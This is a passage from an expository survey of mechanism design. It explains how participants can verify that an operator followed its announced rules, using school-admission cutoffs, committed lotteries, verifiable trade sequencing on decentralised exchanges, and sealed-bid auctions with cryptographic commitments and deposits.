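| What counts as a deviation | A change that helps someone | Any change | Any change |
| Deferred acceptance | Credible if students see all placements | Transparent only if all schools have the same priority order | N |
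| Boston rule | Not credible | Not considered | 2 |

For deferred acceptance, the difference comes from what counts as a deviation. If a change helps even one student, the new matching must be unstable, because every student likes the proper result at least as much as any other stable matching. In an unstable matching with every seat filled, some student prefers a seat that went to someone with lower priority, and those two students can prove it by comparing rankings, priorities and placements. The index of deferred acceptance would fall from N to 2 if it counted only changes that help someone. The cases that require everyone's information are those in which every student who moves is worse off, as in the exchange of Pia and Quinn.

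Under the Boston rule, two students can always expose a deviation by showing each other their rankings. Published placements don't reveal those rankings, so a student alone cannot tell whether the person who got her seat ranked the school higher or lower than she did.

The appropriate check depends on whether the danger is bribery or a software fault. An official who takes bribes wants to help somebody, so under deferred acceptance with known priorities, publishing every placement would let at least one student detect the favour, though not necessarily a student it had harmed. A software fault, however, can leave everyone it affects worse off, and publishing placements may not expose it even when the priorities are correct. Somebody would have to rerun the rule on the complete set of rankings.

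## What to publish so that participants can check their own results

Rerunning a rule on everyone's rankings would show whether the operator followed it, but few school systems will give parents those rankings. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan (2025) look for less intrusive disclosures that would still let a student check her own placement. They separate the problem of verifiability from that of transparency. Verifiability means that a student gets enough feedback to establish that her placement is correct, which she needs even if the operator is honest. The transparency problem is that a corrupt operator may use a different rule or announce false information, and checking a placement against false information doesn't confirm that it is correct.

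### Checking a placement against a cutoff

A school's cutoff is the lowest score among the students it admitted. A school with seats to spare has no cutoff. Suppose Hill's cutoff is 82, Lake's is 74, and Park still has seats. Maya ranked Hill first, Lake second and Park third, and she has 78 points at each. She missed Hill's cutoff and met Lake's, so she should get a place at Lake. If she receives a letter offering her Park instead, there has been a mistake.

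Under deferred acceptance, publishing one cutoff per school lets every student check her own placement, and no student has to reveal her ranking. The matchings are stable, so no school that a student prefers to her own can have an empty seat or a student with lower priority than hers. Her placement is therefore the highest school on her list whose cutoff she meets.

Maya also needs to know her own score, and the score has to be right. Möller reports that a student's tutor discovered the 2020 error at Boston's exam schools by noticing that the official admissions scores did not match the student's grades. Comparing the score with a correct cutoff would not have revealed the error.

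Hakimov and Raghavan's second way to make placements verifiable is to collect rankings one school at a time. Each student names a school and learns whether it has kept or rejected her before she names another. Maya would apply to Hill, hear that it had rejected her, and then apply to Lake, so she would know why she was placed there.

### False cutoffs

Neither method is enough against a corrupt operator. *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski and Thomas, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the operator publishes cutoffs so high that no student gets a place anywhere. Each student sees that she missed every cutoff but can't tell that the schools are empty.

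An operator can even deviate from its rules while publishing true cutoffs. In the previous section's example, Pia's first choice was East and Quinn's was West, each with one seat, and the operator swapped them. East's cutoff is then Quinn's score there, which is higher than Pia's, and West's cutoff is Pia's score there, which is higher than Quinn's. Both find that they missed the cutoff at their first choice and met it at their second.

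Collecting one choice at a time does not prevent false announcements either, if all feedback is private. The operator can falsely tell Pia that East has rejected her, and she has nothing to check it against.

Hakimov and Raghavan's main result is that the two methods work together. According to Möller, the operator publishes interim cutoffs and gives each student private feedback. The swap shows how this can expose a lie. In the first round, the three students apply to three different schools. To carry out the swap, the operator has to reject Pia from East, and she will object unless the published cutoffs show that East is full and that she scored too low. Quinn will object unless West is shown as full, since it has either kept her or turned her away for someone better, and Rosa will object unless Central is shown as full, for the same reason. But if all three schools are shown as full, Pia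 can tell that the operator has lied, because the two other students cannot fill three seats.

Gonczarowski and Thomas point out that Hakimov and Raghavan assume the operator never leaves a seat empty at a school that somebody wants. The assumption matters because a false cutoff is easiest to expose when a real student holds the seat and can compare the cutoff with her own score, and if the seat is empty, there may be no student who can make that comparison.

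The person who can detect a deviation may also have no reason to report it. Suppose a school has one seat, and two students apply with scores of 80 and 75. The operator gives the seat to the second student, who is a friend's son, and announces a cutoff of 85. The student with 80 points sees nothing odd. Only the friend's son knows that someone with 75 points got in, and he has no reason to complain. The deviation is detectable in the formal sense, but the student who lost her place can't detect it herself. She could if the operator also published names and priorities.

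Hakimov and Raghavan also tested their proposals in a laboratory, using the student-proposing version of deferred acceptance described in the previous section. According to Hakimov's summary, they compared several procedures that carry out this rule and measured how well subjects could use the feedback to verify their own placements. The results strongly supported the proposals, but they are mainly evidence about verifiability. The claim that a corrupt operator cannot escape detection rests on the proof.

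### Reserved seats

Cutoffs are harder to use when a school reserves some seats for particular groups. In China, local authorities typically set aside at least half of the places at selective high schools and divide them among the city's middle schools in proportion to enrolment. A student has one cutoff for open seats and another for the seats reserved for her middle school. If her score meets both, she can't tell which kind of seat she should have been given.

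Suppose a high school has one open seat and one seat reserved for the middle school that Lin and Wei attend. Lin scores 650, Wei 620, and Chen, from another middle school, 638. If the high school fills the open seat first, Lin takes it and Wei gets the reserved seat. If it fills the reserved seat first, Lin takes it, Chen gets the open seat, and Wei is left out. Lin gets in and meets both cutoffs either way.

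In *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, Hu and Zhang (2025) require that every student be able to confirm her school and seat type from her own score and the published cutoffs. They allow two checks, but the same one must work for every student. Under the open-first check, a student who meets the open cutoff should have an open seat, and otherwise a reserved one. Under the reserve-first check, a student who meets her group's reserved cutoff should have a reserved seat, and otherwise an open one.

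Many Chinese cities allocate the two kinds of seat in separate stages, so students know which kind they have from the stage in which they were admitted. The drawback is that a student may have to decide whether to accept a safe place in the first stage or risk losing it for a chance at a better one in the second. Hu and Zhang show that if the city allocates all seats at once, there are essentially only two strategy-proof rules that students can check in this way and that never assign anyone an unacceptable school. Both are versions of deferred acceptance, one for each check.

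Filling a school's seats in a fixed order does not meet the requirement when there are more than two groups of students. For the open-first version, each school must instead run a small deferred-acceptance procedure that treats every applicant as if she preferred an open seat. Hu and Zhang recommend this version because it uses a reserved seat only for a student who could not have got an open one.

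They assume that the published cutoffs are true, so their result addresses verifiability but not a corrupt operator. It also doesn't cover false claims of eligibility. In 2025 a family in Shenzhen reportedly found that an ineligible student from their daughter's middle school had taken a reserved seat they believed should have been hers. If his score was high enough, his admission would have raised the cutoff, and the daughter would have seen that she missed it. To expose the error, someone would have had to check who was entitled to the seat.

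### How much the operator has to publish

Gonczarowski and Thomas measure these tasks by the length of the public notice they require. Each applicant knows the schools' priorities and her own ranking of the schools. There are A applicants and S schools, with A much larger than S. The table gives the length of the shortest notice that always works, ignoring constant factors and logarithmic factors such as the number of digits needed to name an applicant.

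| What students can do with the notice | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Find their own placements | S | S² or A, whichever is smaller |
| Also verify the result jointly | A | A |

With 100 schools and 50,000 applicants, the operator could tell everyone their placement under deferred acceptance by publishing 100 cutoffs. Top trading cycles would need up to 10,000, because a student can trade a high priority at one school for a seat at another, so each pair of schools needs its own cutoff. That cutoff shows how high a priority at the first school is enough to get a seat at the second. But joint verification requires on the order of 50,000 entries under either rule, which is still far fewer than the 5 million it could take to publish every student's full ranking.

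This partly supports the Boston officials who found top trading cycles less transparent, since the results of that rule are harder to relate to priorities but no harder to verify.

Students need a longer notice to verify the result because they have to confirm facts about each other. Suppose four students have first claim on the seats at a popular school, and the number who go elsewhere determines how many seats are left for others. The operator announces that two have gone elsewhere. Each of the four knows only her own choice, so none can check the total. Suppose instead that the operator publishes a notice that all four would accept if the first two had gone, and would also accept if the last two had gone. If the first three had gone, each student's own choice would still fit one of those two cases, so all four would accept the notice even though the total was wrong. The notice therefore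 has to identify who went elsewhere, and its length grows with the number of students.

For top trading cycles, the operator can publish a record of the run that shows which school each student pointed to and which student each school pointed to. Each student can confirm her own choices, and everyone can check the schools' choices against the known priorities.

Deferred acceptance needs a less obvious method. The operator first publishes every placement, which lets students check that the matching is stable. But other stable matchings may exist that are worse for students, as in the case of Pia and Quinn. To rule these out, the operator adds arrows between schools:

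1. For each seat, it finds the students who would rather have that seat than their own.
2. It picks the one with the highest priority there and draws an arrow to the seat she now has.
3. If no student would prefer the seat, it draws no arrow from it.

A loop of arrows means that some students could all move to seats they prefer without making the matching unstable. Gonczarowski and Thomas prove that a stable matching is the correct result of student-proposing deferred acceptance exactly when there is no loop.

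After the operator's swap, Pia is at West and wants East, so an arrow runs from East to West. Quinn is at East and wants West, so another arrow runs from West to East. These two arrows form a loop, which exposes the swap. If the operator leaves out the first arrow, the notice implies that nobody would rather be at East, and Pia knows this is false. If it leaves out the second, Quinn can object. The operator could redirect the first arrow to Central by pretending that Rosa wants East, but then Rosa would object.

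Unlike Hakimov and Raghavan's procedure, this one works even if the operator might leave seats empty. But it requires every student to check, because a particular lie may be visible to only one of them. That fits Grigoryan and Möller's finding that detecting a deviation from deferred acceptance may take information from every participant. With the notice, students don't have to pool that information, but a lie may go undetected if even one student doesn't read it.

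The method also depends on students knowing the priorities beforehand. Gonczarowski and Thomas cite earlier work showing that if students do not know them, verifying deferred acceptance with n students and n schools takes on the order of n² entries instead of n. When a lottery sets the priorities, students will not know them unless the operator publishes information about the draw.

### Lotteries

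An operator that draws lottery numbers in secret can give a favoured child a good number and then apply the matching rule correctly. Publishing the numbers afterwards lets participants check whether the placements follow from them, but not whether the operator drew them at random or ran several draws and kept the one it liked.

The operator can fix this by giving up control over part of the draw. Suppose there is one place left and ten tied applicants:

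1. The operator closes the list, numbers the applicants from 0 to 9, and publishes enough for each of them to confirm her own number.
2. It picks a secret digit, say 7, called the seed, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the digit without revealing it.
3. It names a future public event that will supply a second digit, such as the last digit drawn in next Friday's state lottery.
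4. On Friday the state lottery produces a 6, and the operator reveals its 7. Anyone can check that this is the digit it committed to.
5. The announced formula adds the two digits and keeps the last digit of the total. Since 7 + 6 = 13, applicant 3 gets the place.

The operator chose its digit before it could know the public one, so it could not steer the result. Anyone who rigged the state lottery would not have known the operator's digit. If the two digits are independent and at least one is random, every applicant has the same chance.

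A school system would use much longer numbers and feed the combined value into a published program. The program can calculate each child's lottery number from that value and a private application code, so a family can check its own child's number without seeing anyone else's. If the system also publishes the worst lottery number that each school admitted from each priority group, the family can check the placement too.

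The operator must number the applicants before the draw, because otherwise it could give a friend the winning number. It could also refuse to reveal its seed when it dislikes the result, claim a technical fault and draw again. The rules therefore have to forbid a second draw or penalize the operator for not revealing its seed.

Participants may have to push hard even for much less disclosure than this. New York City uses a lottery to break ties in school admissions, and at first it refused to tell families their children's numbers. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) describes how parents campaigned for disclosure under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The city then agreed to release numbers on request after admissions, and for the 2022–23 season it began giving them to families before they applied.

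Giving families their numbers early makes it harder for the operator to adjust them after seeing which schools each child wants, but the operator could still have given a friend's child a good number in the first place. In August 2025 the city was still withholding cutoffs from past years. Huang and Zhang cite a researcher who estimated them from a survey of parents.

### The order of trades

In some systems, participants' results depend on whom the operator serves first. On a decentralised exchange, a program running on a blockchain trades one digital token for another from a common pool. A miner (or, on some blockchains, a block proposer) acts as the operator by collecting pending trades into a block and choosing their order.

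Suppose the pool holds 100 red tokens and 100 blue ones, and the program sets prices so that the two amounts always multiply to 10,000. A user who takes out 10 red tokens leaves 90, so the pool must then hold 111.11 blue ones, and she pays 11.11. The next buyer of 10 red tokens pays 13.89. An operator who sees the user's order coming can buy first, let her pay the higher price and then sell, which traders call a sandwich attack. Some services promise not to do this, but Ferreira and Parkes observe in *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (2023) that users cannot verify the promise.

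One proposed rule limits how the operator can order trades. After each trade, the operator compares the price of red tokens with their price at the start of the block. If the price has risen, the next trade must be a sale of red tokens, and if it has fallen, the next trade must be a purchase. When only purchases or only sales remain, the operator may process them in any order.

| Step | Sandwich attack | Under the rule |
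|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator buys 10 red for 11.11 | Operator buys 10 red for 11.11 |
| 2 | User buys 10 red for 13.89 | Operator sells 10 red for 11.11 |
| 3 | Operator sells 10 red for 13.89 | User buys 10 red for 11.11 |
| Operator's profit | 2.78 | 0 |

After the operator's purchase, red tokens cost more than they did at the start, so the next trade must be a sale. The only sale in the block is the operator's own, and it reverses the purchase before the user trades.

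Ferreira and Parkes prove that under this rule, each user whose trade is in the block either gets a price at least as good as if hers had been the only trade, or the operator gains nothing by including it. The second case covers ordinary competition. If two users both want 10 red tokens, one has to pay 13.89, but the operator doesn't profit from that. They also prove that no sequencing rule can remove the operator's risk-free profits in every case. Under their rule, such profits can arise when a block contains three or more users' trades, though the guarantee to each user still holds.

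Anyone can check the order because the blockchain records all the trades in a block, and the rule treats the operator's trades the same as everyone else's. The check does not cover trades the operator left out, since the operator still decides what goes into a block. The guarantee also assumes that the pool contains only two kinds of token and that the operator doesn't manipulate prices across several blocks.

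A taxi or delivery platform has no such public record, and its drivers' locations are private. But if its stated rule were to send each job to the nearest free driver, it could publish, for each job, the distance of the driver who got it, which would work like a school's cutoff. Any free driver who had been nearer could object. If the platform published a false distance, the driver who got the job might be the only one to know. A rule for sharing out shifts "fairly" would be harder to check, whether a manager or an AI model applied it, because workers would have no number to compare with their own.

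### Privacy and gaming

Cutoffs reveal little about individuals at a large school, but at a school with one seat, the cutoff is the admitted student's score. The notice that lets students jointly verify deferred acceptance reveals much more, because it lists every placement and its arrows show that certain students wanted a different placement. Publishing the names of students in reserved seats helps others spot anyone who was ineligible, as in Shenzhen, but it also identifies everyone who benefited from affirmative action. Some Chinese cities publish profiles of these students, while others disclose only cutoffs.

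A school system worried mainly about honest mistakes can reasonably start by publishing cutoffs and letting families check their own scores against them. If it is worried about favouritism, it also has to publish placements and priorities, or give the full records to someone who can check them in confidence.

Disclosure can also change what participants do. If the operator collects complete rankings and publishes cutoffs only after the deadline, nobody can use those cutoffs to game that year's admissions. Interim cutoffs can influence students' choices because students see them while they are still choosing. Past cutoffs and early lottery numbers also affect behaviour, especially where students can list only a few schools and have to guess which ones might admit them.

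Telling students their lottery numbers before they apply is often an improvement. Huang and Zhang describe two students who both prefer school A to school B. Each school has one seat, and each student may list only one school. If they don't know their lottery numbers, both may list A, and one of them gets no place. If they do know, the one with the worse number lists B, and both get a place. Before the draw, each still has an even chance of getting A. In Huang and Zhang's laboratory experiments, revealing the numbers beforehand significantly increased the share of students who got a place. This matters in New York, where about 7 per cent of applicants, or some 5,000, went unmatched in the main round in 2021 and 2022, even though they could list up to 12 schools.

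Publishing a cutoff is riskier when participants can falsify what it measures. A child cannot change her lottery number, but if a school publishes that it admitted children living up to 900 metres away, a family outside that distance learns how close a false address would have to be. A school system that publishes distance cutoffs therefore also has to check addresses.

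## Sealed bids with cryptographic commitments and deposits

The lottery in the previous section used a cryptographic commitment to stop the operator from changing its secret digit once it had seen the public one. In a sealed-bid auction, everyone can make such commitments, so bidders fix their bids before the auctioneer can read them, and she has to fix any fake bids before she learns the real ones. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses this idea in a two-round second-price auction where anyone who refuses to reveal a bid loses a deposit. If bidders' values meet certain conditions, the auctioneer then has no profitable safe deviation unless she can break the cryptography. This result is consistent with Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, which concerns auctions without cryptography.

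### What a commitment does

To make a commitment, a bidder puts his bid and a random number, called a pad, through a public formula and sends only the result. To open it later, he reveals the bid and the pad, and anyone can redo the calculation. The formula needs three properties, and each blocks a way of overcharging a bidder who offers $10:

- Hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the bid. Without it, the auctioneer could read the $10 and enter a fake bid of $9.
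- Binding means that nobody can open a commitment to a different bid. Without it, the auctioneer could commit to any fake bid and open it as $9 after seeing the $10.
- Non-malleability means that nobody can turn another person's commitment into a commitment to a related bid. Without it, the auctioneer could convert the sealed bid into a commitment to $1 less, without knowing either amount. Once the bidder opened his as $10, she could open hers as $9.

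In simplified form, the Pedersen scheme, which Ferreira and Weinberg give as an example, uses two public numbers, say 2 and 3, and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. A bid of 5 with a pad of 4 gives 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the bidder sends 16. This hides the bid because every other bid from 0 to 10 also gives 16 with some pad, such as a bid of 1 with a pad of 10.

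The scheme is binding only if the bidder cannot find that second pad. With numbers this small he can, because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, which lets him offset a change in one exponent with a change in the other. Real systems use numbers so large that this relationship is too hard to find, and the receiver picks the second number so that the bidder does not start out knowing the relationship.

On its own, the scheme is malleable. The auctioneer can halve the 16 to get 8, which is a commitment to a bid of 4 with the same pad. Ferreira and Weinberg add digital signatures to prevent this.

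### The deferred revelation auction

The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each bidder commits to a bid and pays a deposit.
2. The auctioneer forwards every commitment to every bidder.
3. Each bidder opens his commitment, and the auctioneer forwards the bids and pads to everyone.
4. The highest opened bid wins if it meets the reserve. The winner pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.
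5. Bidders who opened their commitments get their deposits back. The winner receives the deposits of those who did not.

Suppose the bids are again $10 and $5, with a reserve of $4. The winner has seen two commitments open as $10 and $5, so he knows he owes $5. To charge him $9, the auctioneer would need a third commitment that opens as $9, and she would have had to make it before she knew that anyone would bid $10.

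Bidders do not need to know in advance how many rivals they have or who those rivals are. This matters online, where an auctioneer can invent thousands of bidders. Many other cryptographic protocols assume that most participants are honest, and Ferreira and Weinberg point out that this assumption is useless if the auctioneer controls most of the participants.

A bidder does best to bid his true value, whatever the others have bid, provided they also follow the rules. This is slightly weaker than the usual meaning of strategy-proof, because a rival could, for example, refuse to open his bid whenever a particular commitment appears. Bidders also learn each other's bids, which the proofs in the next section can prevent.

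### Why commitments alone are not enough

The auction needs a rule for commitments that bidders never open. Ferreira and Weinberg count an unopened bid as zero, because waiting for it would let any bidder block the sale, and restarting the auction would mean the auctioneer already knew some of the bids. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) identifies the blocking problem as a weakness of commit-and-reveal auctions generally.

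Without deposits, the auctioneer can plant fake bids and open only the useful ones. Suppose the reserve is 1/2 and there is one real bidder, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The auctioneer commits to a fake bid of 3/4 and waits for the real bidder to open his. If he bid more than 3/4, she opens the fake bid and he pays 3/4. If he bid between 1/2 and 3/4, she leaves it closed and he pays the reserve. The table shows what she earns with and without a deposit of 1/2.

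| Bidder's value | Probability | Honest | Fake bid, no deposit | Fake bid, deposit of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Above 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Expected revenue | | 1/4 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

With many closely spaced fake bids and no deposit, she could charge him almost his full value every time and earn nearly 3/8.

The deposit removes the gain in the middle row. If she leaves the fake bid closed, she collects 1/2 from the bidder but must give him the forfeited deposit of 1/2. If she opens it, the fake bid wins and she sells nothing. Either way, she earns nothing unless the bidder beats the fake bid. A fake bid of x therefore earns her x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4. It reaches 1/4 only at x = 1/2, where the fake bid equals the reserve.

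Two fake bids do no better. With fake bids at 0.7 and 0.9, she collects 0.9 one time in ten. One time in five, the real bid falls between them, and she collects 0.7 but forfeits 0.5. Her average is 0.13.

A smaller deposit would not be enough. With a deposit of 0.4, a fake bid of 0.55 earns the auctioneer 0.2525 on average, slightly more than the 0.25 from running the auction honestly. Ganesh and Zhang (2025) prove in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* that when values follow an exponential distribution, the auctioneer can profit by deviating if the deposit is below the reserve, however many bidders there are.

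### Light and heavy tails

Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a deposit equal to the reserve is enough if the distribution of values has a light tail, meaning that very high values are rare. More precisely, as the price rises, a bidder who is still interested must never become less likely to drop out at the next small increase. Uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition.

Ganesh and Zhang's simpler version of the proof takes one bidder at a time. If he outbids every fake bid, leaving any of them closed could only lower his price, so the auctioneer opens them all. The fake bids then work like a reserve chosen without seeing his bid, which can't be better than the optimal reserve she already had. If a fake bid is higher than his, she can sell to him only by leaving it closed and forfeiting the reserve, so she nets at most his value minus the reserve. With a light-tailed value distribution,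 that amount is never more than his virtual value, which is what an honest seller can expect to extract from him.

The scheme fails when the distribution of what bidders will pay has too heavy a tail. Suppose the chance that a bidder will pay at least p is 1/p, for any p above 1. An honest seller then earns 1 on average at any such price. If the deposit is 100, the auctioneer can plant fake bids of 900, 8,100 and 72,900. If the real bid is under 900, she opens all three and sells nothing. Otherwise, she opens only the fake bids below the real one.

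She usually earns nothing, but the rare sales are so large that she collects about 2.78 on average. She forfeits only about 0.21 on average, because she seldom has to leave a fake bid closed. A larger deposit would not help, since she could raise the fake bids in proportion and earn the same. With more fake bids, she could earn as much as she liked.

No real buyer has unlimited money. Ferreira and Weinberg note that if bidders' values have a known upper limit, a deposit above that limit makes the auction credible whatever the distribution of values. But bidders would then have to deposit more than anyone could pay for the object.

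### The false third bidder

The format almost works for distributions with fairly heavy tails, which lie between these extremes. But bidders communicate only with the auctioneer, so she can show them different commitments at different times. In *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024) describe how she could exploit this with two real bidders, A and B, and a false bidder, C.

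Suppose the chance that a bidder will pay at least p is 1/p², and the deposit is 10:

1. A and B send their commitments. The auctioneer forwards B's to A, tells A that bidding has closed, and asks A to open his. He reveals a bid of 100.
2. B does not yet know that bidding has closed. The auctioneer invents C, commits C to a bid of 110, and sends B the commitments of both A and C.
3. B opens his bid. If it is above 110, she opens C's bid, and B pays 110 instead of 100.
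4. If B's bid is between 100 and 110, she leaves C's closed. B pays 100 and receives C's deposit of 10.

If B bids less than 100, she opens C's bid to B and sells to A, so C makes no difference. A believes there were two bidders and B believes there were three, and neither can find out what the other saw.

The auctioneer gains 10 in step 3 and loses 10 in step 4. If B has beaten A, the chance that B has also beaten C is (100/110)², or about 83 per cent, so cheating pays. With an exponential distribution, where the mean and the deposit both equal the reserve, B would beat C only about 37 per cent of the time, and cheating would lose money whatever A had bid.

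The trick adds little to average revenue because it works only when A's bid is unusually high. Ferreira and Weinberg show that a large enough deposit can make the gain an arbitrarily small share of revenue. They also show that for some of these distributions, no deposit removes the gain entirely when there are two or more bidders.

Chitra and colleagues remove it by having everyone send commitments and openings over a public channel that all the others see at once, as in an auction room or on a public blockchain. The auctioneer can still add fake bids, but she cannot delay, alter or suppress anyone's message. She also has to close the bidding for everyone at the same moment, so she cannot base C's bid on A's. The two-round auction is then credible for these heavier tails if the deposit is large enough.

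The deposit that they prove sufficient is

r × (n/α)^((1 − α)/α) × (1/(1 − α))^(1/α),

where r is the reserve, n is the number of bidders, and α, between 0 and 1, is the slowest rate at which a bidder's virtual value rises with his value. A lower α allows a heavier tail. The table gives the result for ten bidders, along with the share of interested bidders who remain when the price doubles in a typical distribution of each kind.

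| α | Share remaining when the price doubles | Deposit, as a multiple of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/16 | About 15 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 80 |
| 1/4 | About 2/5 | About 202,000 |

A more exact condition from Ganesh and Zhang reduces the 15 to about 11 but hardly changes the other two figures. When half the bidders remain at each doubling, as in the 1/p example, no deposit is large enough, even with public broadcast. This can happen with only one real bidder, so the auctioneer has no messages to withhold.

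### Deposits that grow with the price

Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022), in *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, keep private communication but make the deposit rise during the auction:

1. Each bidder commits to a bid and deposits the reserve.
2. The price rises in large steps, for example by doubling. At each step, a bidder whose bid exceeds the current price raises his deposit to the next price. The others quit, but their commitments still count.
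3. When no more than one bidder is left, everyone opens their commitments, including those who quit.
4. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest or the reserve. Anyone who refuses to open a bid, or who quit at a price that does not match it, forfeits his deposit to the winner.

Suppose the reserve is 1, a real bidder has committed to 6, and the auctioneer has planted a fake bid of 20. The price rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the real bidder quits at 8. The auctioneer would now like to leave the fake bid closed and sell to the real bidder, but she would lose the fake bid's deposit of at least 8 and collect at most 6 from the sale. She could have withdrawn the fake bid at a lower cost when the price was 2, but she did not know then how far the real bidder would go.

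She is therefore in much the same position as an auctioneer who invents a rival in an ordinary ascending auction. Essaidi and colleagues prove that if all bidders' values come from the same distribution, the format is credible for every distribution with a finite best reserve, including the 1/p example.

The large steps also save time. With 1,000 bidders whose values follow the 1/p distribution, an ordinary ascending auction that raises the price by 1 each round takes on the order of 1,000 rounds, while doubling the price takes about ten. Even larger steps need fewer rounds but increase the deposits. A bidder never deposits more than twice his bid when the price doubles each round, but he may have to deposit nearly a thousand times his bid when it rises a thousandfold.

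| Format | Rounds | Distributions for which it is credible | Channel | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only | 2 | Fails even for uniform values | Private | None |
| Deferred revelation | 2 | Light tails | Private | The reserve |
| Ascending version | Few on average, but no fixed limit | Any with a finite best reserve | Private | Rises with the price |
| Broadcast version | 2 | Light tails, and heavier ones if α is above 0 | Public | The reserve for light tails, a multiple of it for heavier ones |

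### Selling more than one item

These results cover the sale of one object. Selling several gives the auctioneer new ways to cheat. If she has two identical items, for example, she can announce three and make sure that one of her own fake bids wins. Ganesh and Zhang prove that she gains nothing from this over a public channel, and that a deposit equal to the largest reserve is still enough to deter cheating when the distributions of bidders' values have light tails. They also extend the ascending version to several items.

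The proof requires that the possible sets of winners form a matroid. This means the seller can always drop a winner, and if one permitted set is larger than another, some bidder from the larger set can join the smaller one. An auction of identical items to bidders who each want one qualifies, as does an auction with a separate quota for each region.

When bidders communicate with the auctioneer privately, selling several items requires larger deposits. Suppose there are two items and two real bidders who do not know about each other. The auctioneer shows each of them the same two fake bids, both high enough to beat him. By leaving one fake bid closed, she can sell to both bidders but forfeit only one deposit. Ganesh and Zhang show that with k items, deposits of k times the reserve are enough to prevent this, if the auctioneer can prove that she destroyed the forfeited money.

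Outside matroids, no deposit is large enough to guarantee that the auctioneer can't profit by leaving a fake bid closed. Suppose some buyers want a whole package and others want only part of it. The reserve is 1, the deposit is 10, and the only serious real bidder offers 15 for a part. The auctioneer invents two bidders who each bid 12: X, who wants another part, and Y, who wants the whole package. If she opens both fake bids, X and the real bidder together beat Y, and the real bidder pays 1. If she leaves X's bid closed, the real bidder has to beat Y alone and pays 12. She loses the deposit of 10 and keeps 2, which is more than the honest price of 1. If the deposit were higher, she could raise both fake bids by the same amount. In a matroid, leaving a fake bid closed never raises a real bidder's price.

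Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, consider markets for shared computing capacity, in which AI agents on people's phones might buy services from nearby servers. Suppose a server can supply three units, with at most two going to each agent. One agent bids 10 per unit and another bids 5. The first gets two units and should pay 5 in total, the value of the one unit it takes from the second agent. If the operator pretends the second agent bid 6, it can charge the first agent 6.

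On the test markets that Lovén and colleagues computed, misreporting real bids in this way raised the operator's revenue by no more than about 0.02 per cent of the total value the market created, while inventing bidders raised it by 0.9 to 2.2 per cent. Checks on a public record of the auction caught every kind of tampering the researchers tried, but a fake bidder got through when they removed the step that compares bidders with a list of registered participants. Such a list prevents fake bids directly, but somebody has to vouch for the people on it, so deposits are most useful where nobody can do that.

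### Locked money, lost connections and speed

Honest bidders, including those who lose, also have to put up deposits. A deposit equal to the reserve may be tolerable, since anyone who hopes to win must be ready to pay at least that much. Larger deposits are much harder to justify. In the table's row for α = 1/2, the average bidder in a typical distribution values the object at twice the reserve, so a deposit of 80 times the reserve is 40 times what the object is worth to him. Chitra and colleagues acknowledge that the need for large deposits is a limitation of their design.

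A bidder can also lose a deposit by accident. Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance of losing his connection before he can open his bid. With two uniform bidders and a deposit of 1/2, this costs him 0.005 on average, which would keep out only bidders whose values are within about 0.01 of the reserve. With a deposit of 80 times the reserve, the same risk costs 0.8 of the reserve, more than most of the ten bidders could expect to gain by taking part. If communication is private, the auctioneer could falsely claim that a bidder's opening never arrived. The bidder might struggle to prove otherwise, whereas on a public channel everyone would have seen his message.

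Another option is a commitment that other people can force open. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions* describes Riggs, an auction system that uses such timed commitments. The auctioneer cannot keep a fake bid closed, so she has to choose it without knowing the other bids and is bound by the result. A bidder with a bad connection also does not delay the sale. Chitra and colleagues object that timed methods rely on stronger cryptographic assumptions and make the auction slower.

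Ferreira and Weinberg limited their auction to two rounds with online advertising in mind, where speed is a particular concern. Two rounds may be feasible, but every commitment and every opening has to reach every bidder within milliseconds. The ascending version needs an unpredictable number of rounds, and public blockchains generally take seconds to record a message. The private two-round version therefore suits advertising best, but it is fully credible only if advertisers' values have light tails. Ferreira and Weinberg report that demands for transparency have so far led major ad exchanges to switch to first-price auctions, a simpler remedy.

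### What the deposit does not deter

An auctioneer loses the deposit for keeping a fake bid closed, but not for opening one. An official who favours an $8 bidder over a $10 one, as in the earlier first-price example, can plant a fake bid of $100 and open it. The $10 bidder will conclude that somebody else bid more, and the official can quietly sell the object to the favourite for $8. Public broadcast does not prevent this if bidders cannot see who receives the object.

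An auctioneer who wants revenue could also win with a fake bid and reopen the sale under another name, as in Sornwanee's example. This is more dangerous here than in a first-price auction, because an opened bid is the most the bidder would be willing to pay. Ferreira and Weinberg, like Akbarpour and Li, assume it does not happen. Publishing the winner's verified identity would expose both schemes in many cases, but it would also remove the anonymity that bidders may have wanted.

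## Zero-knowledge proofs that the announced rule was applied

In the previous section's auctions, bidders had to open their bids to everyone before anyone could check the result. A zero-knowledge proof makes that unnecessary. It convinces a checker that a statement is true, such as "the second-highest of these sealed bids is $5", and reveals nothing else. It offers three guarantees:

- If the statement is true and the prover follows the instructions, the checker will accept the proof.
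- If the statement is false, the prover has almost no chance of getting the checker to accept it, whatever she does.
- The checker learns only that the statement is true. He could have made up an identical-looking record of the exchange without knowing the prover's secret.

An operator can use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the reports or the rule itself secret. The case of a secret rule is easier to understand, because the rule can be a single number.

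### A price the buyer never sees

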